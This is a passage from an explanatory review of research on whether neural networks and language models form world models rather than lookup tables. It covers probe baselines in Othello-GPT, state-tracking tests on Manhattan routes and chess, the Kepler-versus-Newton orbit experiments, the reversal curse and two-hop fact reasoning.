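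In another variant, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. The same list of moves can then lead to two different boards, and both may be possible for much of a game. The network mostly used one shared board for the two games. When the researchers edited the board with a probe from the wrong game, the network's predictions changed almost as accurately as with a probe from the right one.

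The network stored extra information only for squares where the games disagreed. One feed-forward layer marked these squares, and one part of the next attention layer passed on which game's rules to apply. To test this mechanism, the researchers used positions that fitted both games and looked at moves legal in only one of them. Of the probability the network gave to such moves, 48% went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Changing activations in the mechanism could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

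There is no reason to expect two lookup tables, or two separate bags of heuristics, to share a board, so the sharing fits an organised representation much better. It doesn't settle how the network calculates flips, because the network could still use heuristics to fill in a shared board.

### How much is a probe score worth?

Even a very accurate probe can mislead. One danger, which worried Mitchell, is that the probe learns the task by itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with *control tasks*, in which the researcher gives each word a random label and trains the probe to predict those labels from the network's activations. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, we can learn little about the network from its score on the real ones.

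Another danger is that the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a prediction program can reach from simple features of the input, without the network. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could reach from the complete input. The useful figure is how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

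share of the gap = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg set the floor using facts about the moves, without calculating which discs flipped. A program that always gave the most common answer would be right for 46% of squares. One that used the position of the square and the number of moves so far got 62% right. Adding information about the last few moves raised this to 66%, and adding a record of who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago raised it to 80%. This last floor amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

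In Garg's experiments, a linear probe for black and white scored about 74%, well above the two lower floors but below the strictest one, so it gives no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. But a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99% on the same network, covering 92% of the gap between a similar floor of 81% and a perfect score. A low score therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, because the researcher may have chosen unsuitable labels.

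Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white scored 89%, which is 45% of the way from the floor to 100%. This understates what such a probe can do, because Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. Their nonlinear probe was correct about 98% of the time, which would be roughly 90% of the way if the same floor applied.

The choice of floor also limits what the comparison can prove. Garg notes that a program with rough rules for flipping discs would set a higher floor. The comparison shows that the network uses more than the placement of discs, but not whether it works out flips with a bag of heuristics or an exact method.

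When the data change, a probe's score should be compared with its ceiling, because the score can fall even if the network's representation hasn't got worse. In another of Garg's experiments, networks combined the results of simulated scientific studies, and a probe read how much weight the studies deserved in total. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the results now contained less information. The share of the gap that the probe covered went from 78% to 82%, so the networks were using the available information about as well as before.

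### Places and dates

Garg applied the same comparison to Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 study of Llama 2, the one whose map Marcus disputed. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model news headlines and the names of places, people and works, then trained linear probes to read the location or date from the activations at the end of each name or headline. For the floor, Garg predicted the location or date from spelling alone, broken into pieces of two to four characters. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always giving the average location or date.

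| Type of name | Floor from spelling | Probe, smaller model (7 billion parameters) | Probe, larger model (70 billion) | Share of the gap, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
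| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

The spelling of a place name reveals a surprising amount about its location. Some names contained a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and many in New York contained a borough or a number. But for places worldwide and in the US, the probes still scored far above what spelling alone would allow, so most of the rest of their score came from the model.

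For New York, however, the smaller model's score was below the floor, and the larger model's was within the floor's margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that the largest model did best on New York and suggested that larger models may form maps of individual cities. These scores don't support that suggestion, since a larger model may just make better use of borough names. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole boroughs out of the probe's training data, the probe located places in those boroughs only slightly better than chance.

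The shares in the table are approximate. Nobody can calculate the real ceiling for this task, so Garg set it at 1, which makes the probes look worse. The current floor may make them look better than they should, because a better program for reading spelling would raise it.

Comparing the model with a baseline that uses only spelling answers just part of Marcus's objection. The comparison shows that the model adds knowledge from its training, but that knowledge might still be little more than which place names tend to appear together in text. To test this, researchers would need a second baseline that uses counts of nearby words.

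Other famous results fare very differently under the same comparison. Researchers had reported that probes could read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations with 94–98% accuracy. Garg got 92–98% from the words of the conversations alone, as you would expect from role-plays written to reveal these traits. The probes' scores therefore can't show whether the model represents its users.

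The evidence was stronger for probes that tell true statements from false ones. Researchers trained these probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where the probes were right 97% of the time. A program that used only the wording of the statements was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Changing the subject made the test more convincing because clues in the wording of the number statements were no help with translations.

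### Present in the activations, but is it used?

Baselines and control tasks can't show that a network uses the information a probe finds. Editing Othello-GPT's internal activations showed that it does use its representation of the board, but a study of chess networks found that most of the board representations its probes could read had no causal role.

In *MetaOthello*, some information is easy to read from a network but has little effect on its moves. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips, a probe could read which game was likely being played from layers 5 to 8, with about 90% accuracy. Chawla and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the variant. At layer 5, this made the network favour moves that were legal in the variant. At layers 6 to 8, a similar push did very little, although the probe worked just as well there. By then the network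 had probably already applied one set of rules or the other.

A comparable test for places would shift a city's activations along the probe's east–west direction. If the model uses those coordinates as a map, its answers about the city's distance to other places, its neighbours and its time zone should change together. If only its answer about longitude changes, the coordinates are closer to an entry in a table.

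Interventions also have limits as evidence. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before Othello-GPT changed its predictions. They suggest that later layers may still draw on unedited information from earlier ones, or that the network may undo the edit. So an edit with no effect doesn't prove that the representation is unused, because the edit may have been too weak. An edit that works shows that the representation affects the output, but the network may also compute the same answer in other ways, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in the game.

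### Keeping what the task needs

Most probing studies look for a complete copy of the world's state. A network trained for one task may not need one, just as a nurse who can remember only two bits of information about each patient does best to forget the pulse.

The two versions of Othello-GPT show how the task affects which details matter. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the network's chosen move. In the network trained on random legal moves, almost all the squares with a large effect were those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered. That makes sense, because a strong player has to consider the whole position, not just whether a move is legal.

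In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) found a similar effect in language models. The models read a text about objects in containers and had to move the objects to reach a given goal. The researchers used separate probes for information that helps predict how the whole scene will change and information that helps only to reach the goal. Models trained further on the task kept the goal-related information more strongly, at the expense of the full state of the scene, so a probe for the complete state alone would have underestimated them.

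Chawla and colleagues measured how rarely a network needed an internal representation of the board that had decayed. In their most extreme variant, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Very few games of this variant also follow the rules of ordinary Othello for long. Among 20 million random games, about 19,500 would still be legal in both after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one after twelve. When a longer sequence was legal in both games, the best predictions came from treating it as ordinary Othello.

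On such sequences, a probe read about 99% of squares correctly for the ordinary board but only 67% for the variant's board. The same network represented the variant's board accurately in typical games of the variant, so it could follow those rules and failed to represent the board only where doing so was almost never useful. Without a baseline for this variant, it is unclear how much of the 67% reflects a real memory of the board. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the variant at layer 2, the probe's accuracy on the variant's board rose to 77%, so the network could still work out some of the missing board.

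## Which tests of behaviour can tell a model from a lookup table?

The most useful tests check whether a network continues in the same way from the same situation, however it got there, and whether it can apply its knowledge to a new task. Counting how often its next move is legal reveals much less. Unlike probes, these behavioural tests need only the network's outputs, but researchers can run them only in domains whose true structure they know, such as board games, street maps and planetary orbits.

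### A guesser that is almost always right

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified game of Connect Four to show what is wrong with counting legal moves. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and nobody wins. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

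Now take a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random. It can make an illegal move only if at least one column is full. A column that holds up to n discs has n + 1 possible heights, and n of them leave room for another disc. The share of states in which all seven columns have room is therefore

(n / (n + 1))⁷

For columns six high, this is 34%. For columns 1,000 high, it is 99.3%, so the program looks almost perfect although it contains no information about the board.

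Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has the rules completely right if, after every possible sequence of moves, it allows all the legal next moves and no others. But a network that scores almost perfectly on this test can still be very far from having the right model.

### Same state, same future

Their alternative builds on the *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. It implies that if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. That sequence may have to be long. Suppose the first column holds 996 discs in one position and 990 in another, and the other columns are nearly empty. All seven moves are legal in both positions. The difference appears only when players drop five more discs into the first column, because the fifth fits on top of 990 discs but not on top of 996.

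Write q(s) for the state that a history s leads to, and M(s) for all the continuations that the network accepts after s. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a small threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments. The *compression* test then requires that

if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then M(s₁) = M(s₂)

The *distinction* test requires that

if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then M(s₁) and M(s₂) differ exactly where the legal continuations differ

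To test compression, the researchers take two histories that lead to the same state and have the network generate 30 continuations of one of them. The pair fails if the network rejects any move in these continuations when they follow the other history. The test of distinction gives two scores. Precision is the share of differences in the network's continuations that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces.

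The random guesser shows why both tests are necessary. It treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect score for compression but a recall of zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks that learned to give directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north, east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes that imitated the effects of traffic, and a third from random walks.

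On pairs of places that had not been endpoints of the same training route, the shortest-route network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Older tests also made the networks look excellent, but the new ones did not:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
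| Nearly shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wanderings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The recall scores are unfair to the first two networks. A driver with a perfect map who only takes the shortest route would reject most legal turns, and so miss many real differences between places. Compression is fairer, because this driver would continue the same way from a given corner however they had reached it. However, the histories in the compression test were random walks, which look quite unlike shortest routes. The researchers kept only walks in which the network accepted every step, but many must still have been unfamiliar to it.

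The compression test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 40 turns each give a network 1,200 chances to fail. If it had a one-in-1,000 chance of rejecting each turn, independently of the others, it would pass only 30% of the time. The random-wandering network passed every time when the researchers compared only the next turn. Its score of 0.50 therefore shows that its continuations often disagree somewhere, but not that they disagree by much.

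### A map with flyovers

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. They kept every intersection in its true place and collected 6,400 routes from a network. Their program drew every real street that a route used. When a route included an impossible turn, the program added a false street, choosing the one that allowed as many of the following directions as possible.

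The map from the random-wandering network contains streets that run in one direction but are labelled with another, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. About 20% of the network's routes were invalid, a much higher share than in the main tests, because the researchers chose the endpoints at random. To check whether random errors alone could produce such a map, they took correct routes and added random errors to the same share of them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

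The researchers also tested whether the networks could cope with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's direction with a random legal one. (Popular accounts describe this as closing some of the streets, but the streets all stayed open.) The table shows the percentage of trips that still reached the destination by a valid route:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
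|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wanderings | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 directions, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step puts at least one detour into roughly a third of trips. About a third of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. The network trained on random wandering had many roundabout routes in its training data, and its performance hardly dropped until detours were very frequent, despite its strange map.

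### A table could pass

Success on new pairs of places doesn't quite rule out a lookup table, because the researchers kept only the pairs of endpoints separate between the training and test data. If a training route from A to C passes through B, it also contains the shortest route from B to C, which may be one of the test questions.

A table listing the best next turn for every intersection and destination would have about 21 million entries. The training routes contain about five times as many turns, though spread unevenly. With eight possible directions, each entry takes three bits, or 63 million bits for the whole table. The shortest-route network has 89 million parameters, so even at 2 bits per parameter it could store nearly three such tables.

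A network with this table would also pass the compression test and handle detours, provided it always kept track of its current intersection. These tests therefore show whether a network tracks the state, but not whether it works out the best turn from a map or looks it up.

### Othello and seating plans

Of the two Othello networks whose boards researchers had probed and edited, only the one trained on random legal games did well on the compression test, scoring 0.98. It also scored at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. When researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship network's games remained free of illegal moves, compared with 97% for the other network. As in Manhattan, training on varied, random data produced better state tracking than training on expert data.

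Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements still possible. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either one. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression.

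The study reports its best compression score inconsistently. According to the main text, no model exceeded 40%, but the table gives 0.53 for the 110-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. According to the appendix, none exceeded 0.35, which is the second-highest score in the table. The 0.53 may be a mistake, since the table gives the same figure for that model's distinction recall.

All eight models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test on current ones. Later puzzle tests give only indirect evidence, because they measure accuracy and can't show whether a model treats equivalent descriptions alike. In *FINEREASON* (2025), the early reasoning model o1 judged partly solved Sudoku puzzles correctly 81% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 52%, about the same as guessing. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that models still struggled with seating puzzles, often placing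 the first few people correctly and then breaking an early condition when they placed a later person.

### Why equal situations get different treatment

A transformer can look back at any earlier token. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that this removes the pressure to summarise the past in one compact state. A *recurrent* network has to fit everything it will need later into a summary of fixed size. To push transformers towards a similar summary, the researchers add a training task in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next summary from its current one and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and next-token prediction are perfect, the summary contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. They also report that the networks become more accurate and represent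 the past more compactly.

Another idea is to train networks to predict several tokens ahead, so that histories with the same future get similar representations. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that this works but can also strengthen false links. They trained a tiny network on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D, which neither path contains. C and D both lead to E, so training did not fully separate them. The researchers reduced such illegal shortcuts by also training the network to predict its own later activations. They report that this made networks more robust to disruptions in the Manhattan task.

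### Learning a new task from a few examples

Someone who understands a domain can use that knowledge for a task they haven't practised. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, although it does not read activations. A learner's *inductive bias* is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when it extends a few examples to new cases.

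For Othello, they give each board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on 100 labelled move sequences, then look at the labels it gives to new sequences. They repeat this 100 times with different random labels. There is no right label for a board outside the examples, but if the network thinks in terms of boards, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label. If f(x) is the label for sequence x, the two scores are based on

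respecting states: P(f(x) = f(x′)), when x and x′ lead to the same state

distinguishing states: 1 − P(f(x) = f(x′)), when they lead to different states

The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They also tested networks on a simpler world. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads with a frog that calls out whether it is jumping left, jumping right or staying put. A network should work out where the frog is from the calls alone. Networks did well with two or three pads and worse with more. With five, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This fits Teoh and colleagues' argument about recurrence.

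In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game did not improve either score. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both networks to predict which colour had more discs, the one that had learned Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Othello training clearly gave the network some useful information about the board, even though the test with random labels on a hundred openings didn't reveal it.

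The networks' mistakes suggest that they had learned only as much about the board as predicting legal moves required. The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

### Kepler or Newton?

The best-known result from this test is about planets. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides:

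F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. After training on 1% of the positions in our own solar system, it predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

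In a larger test, the researchers trained the model on force strengths from thousands of systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include the distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

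The strange formulas show that the network did not extend its knowledge of orbits to forces. They don't show that it contained five laws of gravity, because a formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law. Three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a small version of the task in which nobody told them that the numbers were forces.

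Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens with random initial embeddings, so neighbouring positions were unrelated until training. A linear probe on the trained embeddings explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and points on a circular orbit bunched into four clumps. A network can't calculate r or the force without accurate positions.

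Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers rather than tokens. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, so the researchers added noise to the positions in the training data, which taught the networks to recover from such errors. These networks predicted orbits better than those using tokens, but forces still did not appear clearly in their activations.

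What made the difference was how far back the network could look. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so two positions are enough if the network can work out the acceleration. When Liu and colleagues limited a network to the last two positions, a linear probe explained 99.9% of the variation in force. With the last 100 positions, it explained only about 90%, but probes could now read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. The network with the long view had found Kepler's model, and it predicted future positions more accurately than the one with Newton's.

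A network that fails a test for Newton's model may still have another organised model, rather than only a lookup table. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a model the researcher names in advance.

The reply leaves much of the original challenge open, though. Liu and colleagues always used the same solar mass, so a planet's position was enough to determine its acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, some stars had ten times the mass of others, and a star's mass can't be worked out from two positions. The formula also shows that a network limited to two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the next one, so finding the force in its activations is not very surprising. Liu and colleagues looked for forces with linear probes, so we don't know whether their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

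### An opponent that looks for mistakes

All these tests use randomly chosen cases, so they could miss rare but serious gaps. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for such gaps in chess. They call a network *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. Their program plays White, makes only legal moves, and tries to get the network to choose an illegal one.

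Researchers trained 24 networks on random games, expert games and ordinary human games. The networks trained on the larger sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Even at 99.75%, a network that makes 70 moves per game should play about 84% of its games without an illegal move.

None of the 24 networks was sound. The strongest attack picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply. Against a network trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, this forced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 17% when White played the network's own preferred legal moves.

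A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed much less often when games started from openings in its training data, making an illegal move in just under 40% of games against the strongest attack. When games started with 60 random moves, 30 by each side, the figure rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed sound because it kept games close to the kind it was trained on.

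Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't depend on how long a game has lasted, so a network that used only the current position should not have failed at that point.

### Does an illegal move disprove a model?

One illegal move proves that a network isn't sound, but the network could still have what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a local model, which holds in only some situations. Similarly, someone who puts Reno in the wrong place could still have a mental map of the United States.

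The failures are also far fewer than a lookup table of games would produce. After 60 random moves, a position is very unlikely to appear in any recorded game, so the table would have no entry for it. Yet when White continued to play random legal moves from there, the Lichess network played about half the games without an illegal move. A program that applied the exact rules would never make one. We would expect the network's result from either a bag of heuristics or a partial model.

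The kind of mistake a network makes could help to tell a model from a lookup table. If a network tracks the whole board but places a bishop on the wrong square, its illegal moves should be legal on that mistaken board, much as misplacing one city on a map changes many distances at once. Balogh and Jelasity checked this with an attack that tries to make a linear probe misread the board. In networks trained on 500,000 games, 26–58% of the illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe read, compared with only 2–19% in networks trained on the largest sets of games. In these better networks, the activations usually contained a board that ruled out the illegal move, but the network made it anyway.

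Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board the probe finds plays no causal role in choosing moves. One further reason they give is that training networks to represent the board explicitly made them hardly any sounder. Another is that the changes to the activations that most affected the probe's board were almost at right angles to those that most affected the chosen move. The second reason is weak evidence, because in a 768-dimensional space almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles.

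They also read the board only from the last layer. By then, a network may already have used the board to choose its move, as seems to happen in the Othello networks that stop responding to edits in later layers. To test this, researchers would have to edit the board in the middle layers of these chess networks and see whether the moves change to match.

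## Do the facts a language model has learned hang together?

The facts a language model has learned are only partly connected. A model can often state a fact when asked one way but not another, yet it can also combine scattered facts to reach conclusions that no table of separate answers would contain. Ordinary text has no complete set of rules, as a board game does, so researchers ask about one fact from several directions, or about something that follows from two facts together, and compare the answers.

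### The reversal curse

If Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. A lookup table needs a separate entry for each of these statements, whereas a world model has one link between the person and the piece of music, which the system can follow in either direction.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by *fine-tuning* GPT-3 (training it further) on invented facts about people. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. The largest GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training text put the description first, but never when it put the name first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training it on other facts in both orders didn't help.

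GPT-3 models of every size reversed a fact almost perfectly when it was in the prompt. So they could handle the logic, and failed only when the fact had to come from their weights.

GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It correctly named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When tested in reverse on the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had supplied, it named the child from the parent only 33% of the time. The fair comparison is therefore 100% against 33%, rather than the usual 79% against 33%. The cause is less certain than with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each name order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

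Much of the failure comes from how language models learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that next-token prediction uses only the preceding text. Training on "A is B" therefore teaches a model to produce B after A, but does not directly teach it to produce A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified network that the weights needed to answer the reverse question stay at zero.

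Associative memory has the same property. Suppose a network stores the link from a to b as W = Φ(a) ⊗ Φ(b), where the embeddings have length one and are nearly at right angles. The two scores are then

from a to b: Φ(a)ᵀ W Φ(b) = 1

from b to a: Φ(b)ᵀ W Φ(a) = (Φ(a) · Φ(b))² ≈ 0

Geometric memory, in its simplest form, would give the same score in both directions.

### Fixing the curse with a second entry

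An early remedy was to train models on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added reversed text, with names kept intact, to the training data, and the models did far better on reversed questions. They argue that adding more ordinary text is not enough, because most facts are rare however much text there is.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether such remedies produce one reversible fact or two separate ones. They compared two kinds of training. In the first, a network sees the words on both sides of a gap and fills it in. In the second, an ordinary language model reads a copy of a sentence with a part hidden, then predicts the whole sentence. The table shows how often the networks answered reversed questions about facts whose reverse they had never read:

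| Facts | Filling gaps | Predicting text after a copy with gaps | Either method, if the gap never covers the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that accuracy falls to zero when the network is not trained to fill gaps that cover A in "A is B". Filling such a gap means producing A from B, which is the same task as answering the reversed question.

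The activations also suggested that the model stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Their activation patterns were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish reversed pairs from certain other pairs of facts. The probe could have missed a more complicated relation between a fact and its reverse.

### Facts that GPT-5 stores but cannot always produce

Newer models still have trouble with reversed questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as *known* only if, without that passage, the model could answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two reversed.

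GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning such models failed to recall 25–33% of them. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from four options.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded with one success out of two, but as known only with four out of four. If a model answered each of the four questions correctly for 93% of facts, and its errors on the four questions were independent, it would know only 75% of the facts (0.93⁴).

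The multiple-choice result is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model has stored a reversible fact. Suppose the question is which of four bands, including Oasis, played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model can recall where each band first played and pick the one that matches, so a lookup table with entries only from band to venue would be enough to answer it.

Written reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not produce directly. It helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. It may help the way the options do, by letting the model suggest candidates and check them.

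### Do people have a reversal curse?

People also find some things harder to do backwards, such as reciting the alphabet. Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people recalled lists less well in reverse order, and some psychologists think the two directions use different mechanisms. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people learn to do something in one direction and can't do it at all in the other.

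Reciting a list backwards is also a poor match for reversing a fact, because it requires keeping track of a whole sequence. Recalling one word of a pair from the other is a closer match. Kahana argued in 2002, from experiments on such pairs, that people recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. By this comparison, GPT-3's complete failure to reverse invented facts is unlike how people remember. Other primates may be more like the networks, since they often fail to reverse an order they have learned.

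### Two facts in one step

Reversing a fact needs one link, but a two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", needs two. A lookup table can answer it only if it has an entry for that exact question, while a world model can find the spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. Researchers don't let the model write out its reasoning in this test, because writing down the spouse's name would turn the problem into two one-step questions.

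Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about couples and birthplaces. For 450 sets of facts, the training also included a question that combined them, such as where a person's spouse was born, and its answer. For another 243 sets, it included only the separate facts. The models recalled these facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

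The models were better at combining two facts when both had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when one was real rather than invented. In the experiment with one real fact, Llama 3 learned, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right. No text could have linked the invented person to the creator, so Llama 3 must have combined two facts, which rules out a strict lookup table. However, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it should have scored nearly 65% if it always combined what it could recall.

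### The right fact in the wrong layers

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on two groups of invented facts, A and B, but used only group A to make two-step training questions. The network eventually answered new two-step questions if the second step came from group A, even when the first came from group B. If the second step came from group B, its accuracy stayed near chance.

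The network had found the intermediate item by its fifth layer. To check this, the researchers replaced the item's activations with those produced by a different fact about the same item. Late in training, the network usually still gave the right answer, so it had learned one representation of the item that it could use across facts.

For a one-step question, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output, so the upper layers never learn to use that answer for a second lookup. When Zhang and colleagues passed the network's activations through the same layers twice, the network could reuse the lower layers for the second step. It then generalised to all the kinds of two-step question.

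Where a fact is stored doesn't fully explain the failure, though. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 to learn first-step facts in its early layers and second-step facts in later ones, and it still failed to combine them. They suspect that a name the network has just retrieved has a different internal form from a name it reads in a question. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this idea and may also explain why real facts were easier to combine, since ordinary text probably gave Llama 3 practice in using them as second steps.

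Success on questions about real people is harder to interpret. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "the United States" only because her name and that country often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). A model may also use both shortcuts and real two-step reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), cited by Balesni and colleagues, found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

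### One fact, a different encoding for each task

The form of a question can affect whether a model answers correctly, even when the question's direction and number of steps stay the same. If a model keeps its facts in a single store and can complete "The capital of France is", it should also pick Paris from a list, as long as it can handle multiple-choice questions at all. It might succeed at one and fail at the other if it has a separate table for each kind of question.

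*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts through 105 saved stages of the training of OLMo 3, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It tested each fact in six ways, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, a fact that the model could already retrieve in one task was still not retrievable in another by the expected stage.

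The kind of task made a large difference to how often facts carried over to other tasks. Leaving aside true-or-false questions, facts the model could produce itself carried over 40–90% of the time, compared with 3–42% for facts it could only recognise, for example in multiple choice.

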